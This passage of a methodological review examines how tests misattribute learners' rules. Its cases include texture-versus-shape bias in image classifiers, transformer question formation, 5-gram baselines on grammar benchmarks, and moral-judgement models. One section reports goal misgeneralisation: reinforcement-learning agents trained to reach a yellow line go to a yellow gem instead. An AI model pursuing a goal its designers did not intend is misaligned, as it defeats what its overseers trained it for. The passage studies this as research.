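Shuffling hurt ResNet50 more than smoothing did. If the network depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have hurt it more, because the small shuffled pieces keep their surface patterns. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, and that training can reduce this dependence, since the same architecture rose from 28% to 62%. Newer methods do not guarantee a reduction. EfficientNet kept only 24%, even though its developers trained it with far more images.

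Some of the remaining gap between networks and people comes from how the networks' answers were scored. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues instead accepted the category with the highest probability, ConvNeXtV2's accuracy without local shape rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The basic ResNet50 rose only to 36%, so the threshold does not explain its weakness.

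The choice of photographs also affects the result. Most of the 800 were ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, and the 16 categories are easy to tell apart. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet50 kept 62% of its accuracy on average when texture was smoothed, compared with 80% on the smaller set, and 24% when local shape was broken up. Local shape was still the more important cue in 88% of the categories, but losing more than a third of accuracy when texture is smoothed is hard to reconcile with the idea that texture barely matters.

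### Whether shuffling removes only shape

Cutting up a photograph destroys shapes, but it also adds artificial straight lines and sudden jumps in colour, and networks might fail because of these additions. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying the lines from a shuffled photograph and pasting them onto the intact one.

With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet50 scored 54% when the lines were added but the pieces stayed in order, and 7% when the pieces were shuffled too. The lines alone therefore removed nearly half of its performance, though shuffling lowered the score much further. The effect of the lines varies between networks. ConvNeXtV2 still scored 91% with the lines and fell to 35% with shuffling. The newly trained ResNet50 scored 55% and 34%, so the lines could account for about two thirds of its loss. The pasted lines also interrupt contours, so their effect doesn't measure the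 artefact alone. Burgert and colleagues ran this check on grids of 2, 4 and 8 pieces a side, but not on the 6 by 6 grid behind their main figures.

Training can affect how well a network handles such damage. Newer training methods often blank out part of a picture or paste in a piece of another, so a network that has seen many cut edges may handle shuffled pieces better even if it depends on local shape as much as before. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which makes the rise from 28% to 62% harder to interpret than the drop to 28%.

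The alterations also differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. The two measures are on different scales, but the imbalance is large enough to matter. A network's performance may drop less after smoothing partly because about half of the texture remains. The shuffled pictures scored 100% for texture, but the calculation caps the score there, so any fine detail added by the new edges could not raise it.

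The same kind of smoothing greatly reduced the performance of networks that classify satellite and aerial images, where fields and residential areas often differ in their surface patterns. This limits the objection, because it shows that the smoothing is strong enough to expose a dependence on texture in at least some networks. ImageNet classifiers could still depend on coarser patterns that survive the filter.

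### Showing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues used a third approach in REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 pictures published in 2026. Each picture shows either a shape or a texture, never both, so the set tests sensitivity.

Their software makes a shape picture by finding the object in a photograph, blurring its interior to remove surface detail, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It makes a texture picture by cutting patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranging them without visible grid lines. The researchers then removed the failed pictures. They chose ten categories that people know mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten they know mainly by surface, such as strawberry and cheetah.

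A network ranks all the ImageNet categories for each picture. If r_i is the rank of the correct category for picture i, the sensitivity over N pictures is

S = (1/N) · (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_N)

The correct category adds 1 to the sum if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate this sum separately for shape and texture, and report S_shape / (S_shape + S_texture) as the network's preference for shape.

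The new pictures are much easier to recognise. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks put the right category first for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, compared with 4% and 21% on the old pictures. Kim and colleagues measured how well people agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It rose from 0.73 to 0.98 for shape and from 0.29 to 0.80 for texture. Part of this rise may come from the task, since participants had to pick out two cues in each old picture and only one in each new picture.

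ResNet-50's sensitivity was 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture. By this measure the model has no preference, whereas in the original test 78% of its answers matched the texture.

The new pictures do reveal an inability to use shape when a network's design makes it inevitable. The comparison included networks that can process images only in small patches. The one limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels cannot detect the whole outline of an hourglass, and its sensitivity was 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture. Sensitivity to shape rose to 0.10 with patches 17 pixels across and 0.24 with patches 33 pixels across.

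The final ratio is more doubtful as a measure of preference, because the network never has to choose between the cues. REFINED-BIAS would assign a 50% preference to a network that recognises every outline and every texture when they appear separately but always follows texture when they conflict. The method also compares the outlines of clocks with the surfaces of strawberries, so the result depends on which categories the researchers picked for each cue.

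The choice of categories clearly affected a second check. Kim and colleagues expected four groups of training methods to increase the preference for shape, and a fifth, adversarial training, to leave it unchanged. Their 20 categories gave exactly this pattern. With categories that neither shape nor texture clearly identifies, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, but adversarial training produced a significant difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. The effects of training may also be weaker or different for ordinary objects.

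### The objections to cue suppression

REFINED-BIAS and cue suppression both cast doubt on the old claim about texture. Kim and colleagues cite the finding that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture in support of their own results, but they criticise Burgert and colleagues' method on three points.

They say it does not fully account for low-level texture. This fits the measurements of the smoothed photographs, and Burgert and colleagues list leftover texture among their study's limitations.

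They also say that the method still depends on a ratio. This objection is weaker here than against the cue-conflict score. Burgert and colleagues divide a network's accuracy on altered photographs by its accuracy on the originals, and they publish the accuracy on the originals. It is between 86% and 97% for every network and for people, so the division cannot make a classifier that is rarely right look like a good one.

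The remaining complaint is that cue suppression misses the effects of training. Kim and colleagues turned its results into a preference score and applied it to their five groups of training methods. The methods designed to encourage the use of shape, a group of only three networks, appeared to push networks towards texture. This would be worrying if we knew independently what those methods do to a network, but the tests are supposed to establish that. Cue suppression also measures reliance, so it need not agree with a score for preference or sensitivity. For example, a network can get better at recognising outlines and still lose just as much accuracy when the photograph is cut up.

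### How much of the texture claim survives

Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks tend to choose the texture answer when shape and texture cues conflict. They also wrote that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures", but a cue-conflict test measures preference and cannot establish reliance.

The results for people show how far preference and reliance can diverge. People chose shape in nearly every conflict, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the photographs on a 3 by 3 grid. The 97% does not show that people ignore shape, because each piece was still a third of the picture wide and people could recognise the object from what remained. Likewise, the 80% that ResNet50 kept without texture does not show that it would choose shape over texture in a conflict. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper, which denies that these networks are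 biased towards texture, is therefore too strong if "biased" refers to preference. Their experiment is much more convincing as an answer to the claim about reliance.

The preference is real for the original pictures, but 22% is not a reliable estimate of its strength. Replacing the background texture with plain white gave ResNet-50 a slight preference for shape. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested pictures in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette, and the networks still preferred texture, but less strongly. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that filling a silhouette with a piece of another photograph can erase the object's inner details and add recognisable parts of something else. The two experiments therefore changed more than the background, and neither gives a reliable estimate.

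People and networks also still differ, because they saw the same pictures and answered very differently. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating the object from the background, so the difference need not mean that networks rely more on an object's texture than on its shape. In a picture that a person sees as a cat against an oddly patterned background, a network may use the background as further evidence of an elephant.

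Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call small local features. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global shapes, while Burgert and colleagues contrast texture with local shape. The neck of a bottle in a picture full of bottles counts as texture in the first scheme and as local shape in the second. A network that recognises objects by such fragments would often give the "texture" answer in a cue-conflict test and also fail badly on finely shuffled photographs, as the basic ResNet50 did. Burgert and colleagues favour the interpretation that the original test detected a real dependence on local features, but that "texture" was too narrow a term for them.

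The effect of the training data has held up better than the figure for any single network. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% on the same pictures after training on repainted photographs, so a fixed feature of the pictures cannot by itself explain the change. Part of the rise could have come from the network getting worse at recognising textures. REFINED-BIAS measures sensitivity to shape and texture separately, and Kim and colleagues used it on a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs. Its texture sensitivity was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, at 0.51 instead of 0.57, but its shape sensitivity rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

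## Unlisted rules and mixtures of rules behind the same choices

The cue-conflict test has no category for small pieces of outline, such as the neck of a bottle. Like every two-way choice, it assigns each answer to one of the two readings the tester had in mind, even if the model used a third rule or a mixture of rules.

Suppose the green diamonds in the dax example's training set were all large, the purple circles were all small, and the learner goes by size. In the test it sees green circles and has to say "dax" or "fep". If all the test circles are large, it says "dax" every time and scores 100% for colour. If half of them are large, it scores 50%, the same as a learner that goes by colour on half the items and by shape on the rest. The learner applies its rule perfectly in both tests, so the tester sees no errors or discarded answers that would suggest a different rule. The tester could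 reveal the rule by varying size separately from colour and shape, but would first have to think of size as a possibility.

### The gem and the line

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then put it in new mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent generally went to the gem, and so did agents from repeated training runs, which suggested that they had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

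Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause and first found a problem with the images. The software shrinks each view of the maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared completely in about half, but the gem in only about 20%.

As a rough calculation, if the two disappearances were independent, the agent would see only the gem in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, and both or neither in the other 50%. An agent that goes to the visible object when only one is visible, and is otherwise equally likely to reach either first, would reach the gem first in 65% of mazes. That is too low to explain a reliable preference for the gem, but well above the 50% that an agent with no preference should score.

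Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, with a fixed size of five squares by five and no dead ends, in which both objects were visible and had pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000. The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. They made one object invisible and let an agent head for the other, and it stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of runs. (This figure is unrelated to the 20% of original mazes in which the gem disappeared.) They therefore count a score of 80% as a full preference. If an agent aims for the gem in a share s of mazes and for the line in the rest, it reaches the gem first in a share

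0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

A raw score of 68% would then mean that the agent aimed for the gem 80% of the time. The correction assumes that the unwanted object doesn't affect the agent's route, which may not always be true. Some agents trained on a red line scored above 80% for it when the alternative was a blue or green line. They seem to have steered around the other line, perhaps because they treated it as a wall.

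### Colour channels as a third reading

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line instead. Neither of the two original readings predicts this change, because a green line, like a red one, has the right shape and the wrong colour.

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so a yellow line appears in two of the grids, or channels. On a black background, the objects look like this:

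| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (in training) | Line | Line |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that many agents learn to detect the line mainly through one colour channel. Suppose an agent looks for a line in the green channel and goes to any other bright object if it finds none. When it is offered a red line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem and goes to it, so the tester records a choice of colour. When it is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it finds the pattern it trained on and goes to the line, so the tester records a choice of shape. An agent that uses the red channel makes the opposite choices. Each agent follows a single rule throughout, and both channels worked equally well in training, so which one an agent uses is arbitrary.

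The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, whose uneven mix of colours may make a channel easier or harder to use. With black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike, as the channel account predicts.

A more direct check used 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. If the account is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because they barely detect the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56), a looser fit than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

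Some agents clearly did something else. One preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that depended on the green channel should have chosen the gem over the red line. This agent may have chosen by shape first and used colour to decide between two lines. Others took 38 steps on average to finish a maze in which both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random, so they must have had a way of searching that used neither colour nor shape.

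The hardest result to explain came from 100 agents trained on a red line against black. The line appears in only one colour channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected all the agents to learn the same thing. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each. The researchers have no explanation for the split. Agents that treat green lines as walls may have avoided the yellow line because of its green component, but nobody has tested this.

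The channel account therefore explains much of the behaviour in the simple maze, but far from all of it. The original label is still partly right, since a channel is an aspect of colour. But most readers would expect an agent that "goes by colour" to go to yellow things, and many of these agents chose a green line over a yellow gem. Agents in richer environments may have a more general preference for colour or shape, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect.

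In their largest experiment, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's starting values and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair. One of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it navigated as well as the others. Another did worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel.

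Anyone who searches this many results will find some oddities by chance, but a strong preference is unlikely to be due to chance in which mazes were used, because with 1,000 mazes the margin of error is only about three percentage points. A researcher who trained ten agents would have had about a 2% chance of including a type that occurs once in 512.

### Two rules for forming a question

Seeds can also determine which grammatical rule a model learns. In a common experiment, a model has to turn statements into questions. For example, "The dog will chase cats that can't swim" becomes "Will the dog chase cats that can't swim?" The model could get this right by moving either the main clause's auxiliary (helping verb) or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules produce the same question for every training example but differ on "The dog that can't swim will bark", where the first-auxiliary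 rule gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?"

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained transformers and older recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, running each type with ten different seeds. All of them averaged at least 95% correct on ordinary test sentences, but none succeeded at producing whole questions when the rules disagreed, so Petty and Frank followed earlier work and scored only the first word. The median share of first words that fitted the main-auxiliary rule was 0.03% for transformers and 32.9% for one kind of recurrent network.

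This scoring counts a recurrent network as following the main-auxiliary rule if its question begins with the right auxiliary, even if the rest is garbled. The conclusion about the transformers is safer, because their outputs overwhelmingly fitted the first-auxiliary rule.

In another task, Petty and Frank had models translate sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself" into a logical formula. The correct formula means that the boy sees the boy. A model that links "himself" to the nearest preceding noun would write that the boy sees the king, and one that also takes the nearest noun as the subject would write that the king sees the king. Petty and Frank counted the three answers separately. Scoring them only as right or wrong would have merged two different mistakes, only one of which follows a rule that fits the training data.

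Later research has contradicted the general claim in the paper's title. Researchers found that transformers can learn the main-auxiliary rule if training continues long after they have mastered the ordinary test, and if they are trained to predict every next word instead of only to translate an input into an output. Ahuja and colleagues (2024) also found that one network can hold both rules in separate subnetworks.

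Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied how training data determine which of the two rules a model learns. Their transformers learned to form questions and to copy statements. The copied statements could have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that can't swim will bark", without revealing the rule for questions, because copying doesn't require choosing an auxiliary. When no copied statements had such a clause, none of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the main-auxiliary rule. When all of them had one, the models strongly favoured that rule.

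Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the results depend on chance. All the models still got 100% on the ordinary test, but on the diagnostic items some runs settled at 100% for the main-auxiliary rule, some settled at 0%, and others kept swinging between high and low scores. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 training steps and measured its instability by the average change between tests:

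TV = (1/|T|) · Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy at test t, and |T| is the number of tests. A run that stays at 0% or 100% has a TV of zero, while one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of 0.6. For an unstable run, the rule a tester reports may depend on when training happened to stop.

### Why an average over seeds can mislead

Suppose 30 of 50 training runs produce models that score 100% for the main-auxiliary rule, and the other 20 produce models that score 0%. The average is 60%, but no model uses the rule 60% of the time. The average would also be 60% if every model used the main-auxiliary rule on 60% of the items and the other rule on 40%, or if every model alternated between the rules during training and 60% of them were using the main-auxiliary rule when tested. These cases lead to different predictions about the next model someone trains, and only the individual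 scores can distinguish them.

Reporting the median doesn't solve the problem. If 25 of 51 runs score 100% and 26 score 0%, the median is 0%. If one of those 26 runs had scored 100% instead, the median would be 100%. Petty and Frank's median for transformers is more informative because their ten runs hardly differed.

An individual model's score can also be misleading, because the model may use neither rule. When the copied sentences were all uninterrupted, Qin and colleagues' models scored about 25% on the diagnostic questions, roughly what guessing would give. Replacing 1% of those sentences with interrupted ones lowered the score to 0%, because the models now consistently moved the first auxiliary. A reader who took the score to measure how often a model uses the main-auxiliary rule would rank the first group higher, although neither group had learned that rule.

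Models that copied interrupted sentences of only one grammatical structure applied the main-auxiliary rule to questions with that structure or a similar one, and guessed on the rest. Their overall score would depend on how many test questions had familiar structures, much as the score for "even numbers" depended on how many multiples of 4 were in the test.

### Grammar tests that simpler rules can pass

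Researchers often test a model's grammar with minimal pairs. Each pair contains two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable, and the test is whether the model assigns the acceptable one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes objections to this method, including that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

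A forced choice also treats all pairs alike, however much the two sentences in a pair differ in acceptability. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a collection of sentences that people had rated for acceptability. On a standardised scale, "John tried to win" scored 1.45 and "John tried himself to win" scored −0.87. But "Sarah counted the change accurately" scored 1.23 and "Sarah accurately counted the change" scored 1.21, although the collection marks the second sentence as unacceptable.

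Vázquez Martínez and colleagues were mainly concerned that models could pass such tests without knowing any grammar. They examined two sets of minimal pairs generated from templates, BLiMP and the simpler Zorro. They compared BabyBERTa, a small language model trained on speech to children, with 5-gram models trained on the same text. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it and cannot represent the structure of a whole sentence. One 5-gram model used words and another used only their parts of speech.

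At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 types of pair and on about a third of BLiMP's 67. This count gives the simple method two chances on each type, and the word version alone won on only 8 of Zorro's 23. BabyBERTa also had the higher average on Zorro, 79% against 63% for the word version, according to the paper's summary table, although the text attributes the 79% to the 5-gram model, apparently by mistake. Even so, the 5-gram models' wins show that many types of pair provide little evidence of grammatical knowledge.

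Hand-written rules did even better, averaging 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP. For one type of Zorro pair, it is enough to choose the sentence whose third-last word is "the". Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote these rules to fit the tests, so the scores show that shortcuts exist, but not whether any language model uses them.

The 2026 benchmark PoSH-Bench includes 5-gram models from the start. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built it to study the claim that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules without inborn knowledge of grammar. They trained transformers and 5-gram models on the same text, after removing sentences that directly demonstrate the right rule for forming questions or for using words like "herself". The test has four categories:

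- Question formation: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- Binding: "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- Islands, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

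Guessing would give 50% in each. The transformer figures are averages over three seeds.

| Category | Transformer, 10M words | 5-gram, 10M words | Transformer, 50M words | 5-gram, 50M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56% | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| Binding | 53% | 45% | 65% | 43% |
| Islands | 68% | 58% | 72% | 61% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 77% | 85% | 75% |
| Average | 64% | 60% | 69% | 59% |

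Yang and colleagues take the transformers' above-chance scores in every category as evidence that they can learn structural rules from indirect evidence. The comparison with the 5-gram model supports this best for binding, where the 5-gram model scores below chance and the transformer improves with more text. The support is much weaker for "wanna" at 10 million words, where the two models score almost the same. For question formation, the 5-gram model scores higher at both corpus sizes, so a score slightly above 50% is poor evidence that a model has learned to identify the main auxiliary.

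The 5-gram model here is a reference learner, a system whose rule the tester knows in advance. Its success shows that a simpler method can earn the same score, but the results for different kinds of question suggest that the transformer reaches that score in another way. With 50 million words, the transformer got 59% right when the question contained a phrase like "the man who did read the book", and 53% when it contained one like "the man who the boy did see". The 5-gram model got 48% and 62%. Results with 30 million words were similar.

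The wrong version of the second kind of question contains "the boy see", an unusual word sequence that a 5-gram model can detect without any information about main clauses. This may explain the 5-gram model's advantage on those questions. The transformer evidently doesn't depend on the same sequences as much. But a model that reliably moved the main auxiliary should do well on both kinds, so the transformer's choices don't fit that rule either.

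## Control conditions that reveal a tilted test

The 5-gram model in PoSH-Bench was useful because Yang and colleagues tested it on the same questions as the transformer. Testers can add other checks like this, each of which detects some asymmetries but misses others. The fruit test, which includes banana shapes coloured orange, can illustrate these checks.

The simplest check is to show each cue alone, as plain outlines and shapeless patches of colour. If the model names 50% of the outlines and 80% of the patches, the combined pictures probably favour colour. This check does not detect answering habits or interference between the cues in the combined pictures.

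A tester can also swap the answers that shape and colour indicate, by adding a banana-coloured orange for every orange-coloured banana. A model that says "banana" whenever it is unsure then gives one shape answer and one colour answer in each pair, so its habit favours neither cue. But if colours are easier to see than shapes, they are easier to see in both pictures, so the swap does not remove that bias.

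Offering "neither" as an answer helps with forced guesses. In the earlier example with a fixed list order, picking the first name on 20 items raised a model's shape score from 50% to 60%. Answering "neither" on those items would have kept it at 50%. But a model that answers "neither" when an outline is too faint will do so mostly on items where it tried to go by shape, so its shape score will still be too low. And a model that uses an unlisted rule may never choose "neither", because that rule can give an answer for every item, as size did for every object in the dax test.

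To check the scoring, the tester can write a reference learner that goes by shape on a random half of the pictures and by colour on the rest. It should score 50%, and any other result points to a fault in the test. If the learner looks up each picture's shape and colour in the tester's records, it will never misread a faint outline, so it can't reveal whether one feature is easier to see than the other. To check that, the tester needs a reference learner that has to look at the pictures.

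Finally, the tester can fully cross the two readings by including items where both predict yes, items where both predict no, and items where only one predicts yes. Crossing exposes response bias and shows how strongly each cue affects the answers. It still misses a third rule that varies with one of the two.

### Three training sets for one green circle

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths combined several of these checks in their dax experiment to separate two inductive biases that a single forced choice mixes together. One is a preference for a particular feature, such as colour over shape. The other concerns how many features the learner uses. A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that explain the labels, while an exemplar-based learner compares a new object with remembered examples on every feature.

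Every learner has to name a green circle, but the training differs. The last two columns show the answers of learners that find colour and shape equally easy.

| Condition | "Dax" in training | "Fep" in training | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
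| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds, purple circles | Dax | Either |

In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle. A rule-based learner answers "dax" because only colour has distinguished the two names. An exemplar-based learner also answers "dax" because the new object's colour matches the daxes and its shape matches nothing it has seen. The condition can't separate the two, but it provides a baseline. A learner that fails here either hasn't learned the colours or can't cope with a new shape, so its other results mean little.

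Partial exposure adds purple circles. A rule-based learner can still go by colour, but an exemplar-based learner now faces the tie between colour and shape described earlier.

Dasgupta and colleagues count "dax" as correct and calculate two measures from the accuracies:

feature-level bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5 for a learner that always classifies by shape to 0.5 for one that always classifies by colour. Exemplar bias is zero for a purely rule-based learner and grows as the purple circles lead the learner to rely less on colour. Some errors cancel in the subtraction used to calculate exemplar bias. A rule-based learner that misreads one green circle in ten, for example, loses the same accuracy in both conditions, so its exemplar bias is still zero. Such errors don't cancel in feature-level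 bias, where a habit of saying "dax" would look like a preference for colour unless the tester also ran the experiment with the names swapped.

The researchers kept the number of training examples and the balance between the two names constant, so neither could explain a difference between conditions. They then measured exemplar bias in two reference learners, the linear logistic regression and the Gaussian process that they had trained on points in a plane. The logistic regression scored zero and the Gaussian process scored high, as they must, given their designs.

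They also varied these designs by degrees. Giving the linear model the product of the two coordinates as an extra input let it use them in combination, which raised its exemplar bias. A penalty that shrinks the model's weights (L2) lowered the bias again, and one that pushes unnecessary weights to exactly zero (L1) removed it. In a Gaussian process, the lengthscale controls how far each training point's influence reaches. Shortening it makes the model depend more on close matches, and this raised the exemplar bias. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks the property it is meant to, at least for points in a plane.

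Results on real data were less clear-cut. In one experiment, a recurrent network classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It classified 84% of the held-out reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition, 30.1% after partial exposure and 19.7% under cue conflict. It therefore had a strong preference for the word as well as an exemplar bias of 0.54. In photographs of faces, exemplar bias varied with how easy the two features were to learn, but it stayed above zero when they were equally easy. The researchers couldn't build matching reference learners for reviews or photographs because they didn't know which features to give those learners.

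A high exemplar bias doesn't prove that a learner compares new objects with stored examples, either. The rule "circles are feps, and everything else is classified by colour" fits all the partial-exposure training. A learner that adopted it would call the green circle a fep, and so have the maximum exemplar bias of 1, without remembering any objects. Dasgupta and colleagues define exemplar-based learning by the use of extra features, which includes this learner, but readers could easily take the term to imply comparison with stored examples.

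Another possible explanation is that learners pick up any correlation between shape and name. Partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58, since circles are always feps. Dasgupta and colleagues trained learners on other mixtures with the same correlation and found accuracy much closer to the zero-shot level. This control is weaker than it looks because those other mixtures must all include green circles. Without green circles, only one mixture gives a correlation of 0.58. In the mixture they used for the photographs, a quarter of the examples in the corresponding class had the combination that was supposed to be held out for the test.

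The difference between the conditions still has practical consequences. Blond men are rare in the collection of faces. Networks trained to recognise men correctly identified 60% of blond men when the training photographs included blond women, and 75% when the researchers left those women out.

### A word-learning test that may be impossible to pass

A control can also remove the evidence the test needs. Children learn that shape usually defines a named category, so after seeing one "zull" they expect other zulls to share its shape, whatever their colour. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small transformers form the same expectation from text.

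The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". "Mundi" names the shape of every blicket, while the other two words name a colour and a texture that vary. The test battery had 1,040 items, of which 80 were first-order. Each first-order item tested a noun from training, with the right shape word and a wrong one as the options. Every model scored 100% on these items.

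Another 200 items, called second-order, tested new nouns. Cacioli made both answer options shape words, because a model with a general bias towards shape words would have passed if the other option had been a colour word. The models scored about 51%, and models trained on scrambled text with no consistent link between categories and shape did about as well. Cacioli concludes that the models memorised individual nouns but did not learn the general principle.

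The second-order items can't support that conclusion. Knowing that all zulls share a shape doesn't tell a learner which shape it is, so without an example of a zull, even one that had fully grasped the principle would have to guess and would also score 50%. A reference learner could have revealed this. Cacioli did run a Bayesian model that correctly inferred from the training text that categories have stable shapes, but its answer options were different, as Cacioli acknowledges. Its success shows that the training text contained the principle, but not that the items could test whether a learner had grasped it.

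In a follow-up experiment, Cacioli put the sentence "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" before a question about zulls, and the average rank of the right shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. If the model had learned the principle, "sallo" should have ranked higher for zulls in particular. But the rank was almost the same, 4.33, when the same sentence came before a question about a different new noun, so the sentence had probably just made the words in it more likely.

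Even this result doesn't show whether the models had learned the principle. Their internal activations for different new nouns were almost identical, because training had never adjusted the numbers that represent those nouns. A model that can't distinguish zulls from other new things can't apply the principle to zulls alone, even if it has learned the principle.

In the most informative control, Cacioli trained models on a text in which shape was stable for one group of nouns and texture for another. On items about the texture group, the models scored 98% to 100% with the usual sentence frame, but 14% to 24% with only the noun. They evidently used the frame to choose between shape and texture words. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models may have defaulted to shape words without the frame, which is one of two explanations Cacioli suggests.

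### Process dissociation

A conflict test places two tendencies on a single scale, so more of one always means less of the other. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* notes that psychologists long treated moral judgement this way. In a typical dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby before it gives them away. Psychologists counted accepting the act as utilitarian, or judging by outcomes, and rejecting it as deontological, or judging by moral norms such as the one against killing. But people may also reject it because they care little about the number of deaths.

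Larry Jacoby's process dissociation, introduced in memory research in 1991, can measure both tendencies. It compares situations in which two processes favour the same answer with situations in which they conflict. Conway and Gawronski (2013) applied it to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. For each dilemma in which deontological and utilitarian principles conflict, they included a version in which a similar harm achieves much less, so both principles favour rejecting the harm.

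Let U be the probability that outcomes decide the answer, and D the probability that the norm against harm decides it when outcomes don't. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. Then

P(reject | both agree) = U + (1 − U)·D

P(reject | they conflict) = (1 − U)·D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U. Suppose Ann rejects the harm in 80% of the dilemmas where the principles agree and 50% of those where they conflict. Her U is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her D is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. Ben rejects it in 55% and 50%, so his U is 0.05 and his D is 0.53. Ann and Ben would have scored the same on the conflicting dilemmas alone, although outcomes affect Ann's answers much more.

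Conway and Gawronski's experiments support separating U from D. Giving people a second mental task lowered U but left D unchanged, and encouraging empathy raised D but left U unchanged.

These numbers assume that each tendency is equally strong in both versions of a dilemma and that outcomes take priority over norms. If norms took priority instead, D would equal the rejection rate in conflicts, which is 0.50 for both people, and U would be 0.60 for Ann and 0.10 for Ben. Ann responds more to outcomes than Ben in either case, but her deontological tendency is stronger than his only if outcomes take priority.

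A more serious problem is that the method counts both guessing and habitual refusal as respect for moral norms. A reference learner that tosses a coin rejects half of everything, which gives it a U of 0 and a D of 0.5. One that always says no gets a D of 1.

### A separate measure of inaction

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, addressed this problem with the CNI model. It adds dilemmas in which a norm requires someone to act, so that doing nothing is no longer always the deontological answer. C is the probability that consequences decide the answer, and N the probability that the norm decides when consequences don't. If neither decides, the person does nothing with probability I. The probability of inaction in each type of dilemma is then:

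| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | (1 − C)·N + (1 − C)·(1 − N)·I | C + (1 − C)·N + (1 − C)·(1 − N)·I |
| A norm requires acting | (1 − C)·(1 − N)·I | C + (1 − C)·(1 − N)·I |

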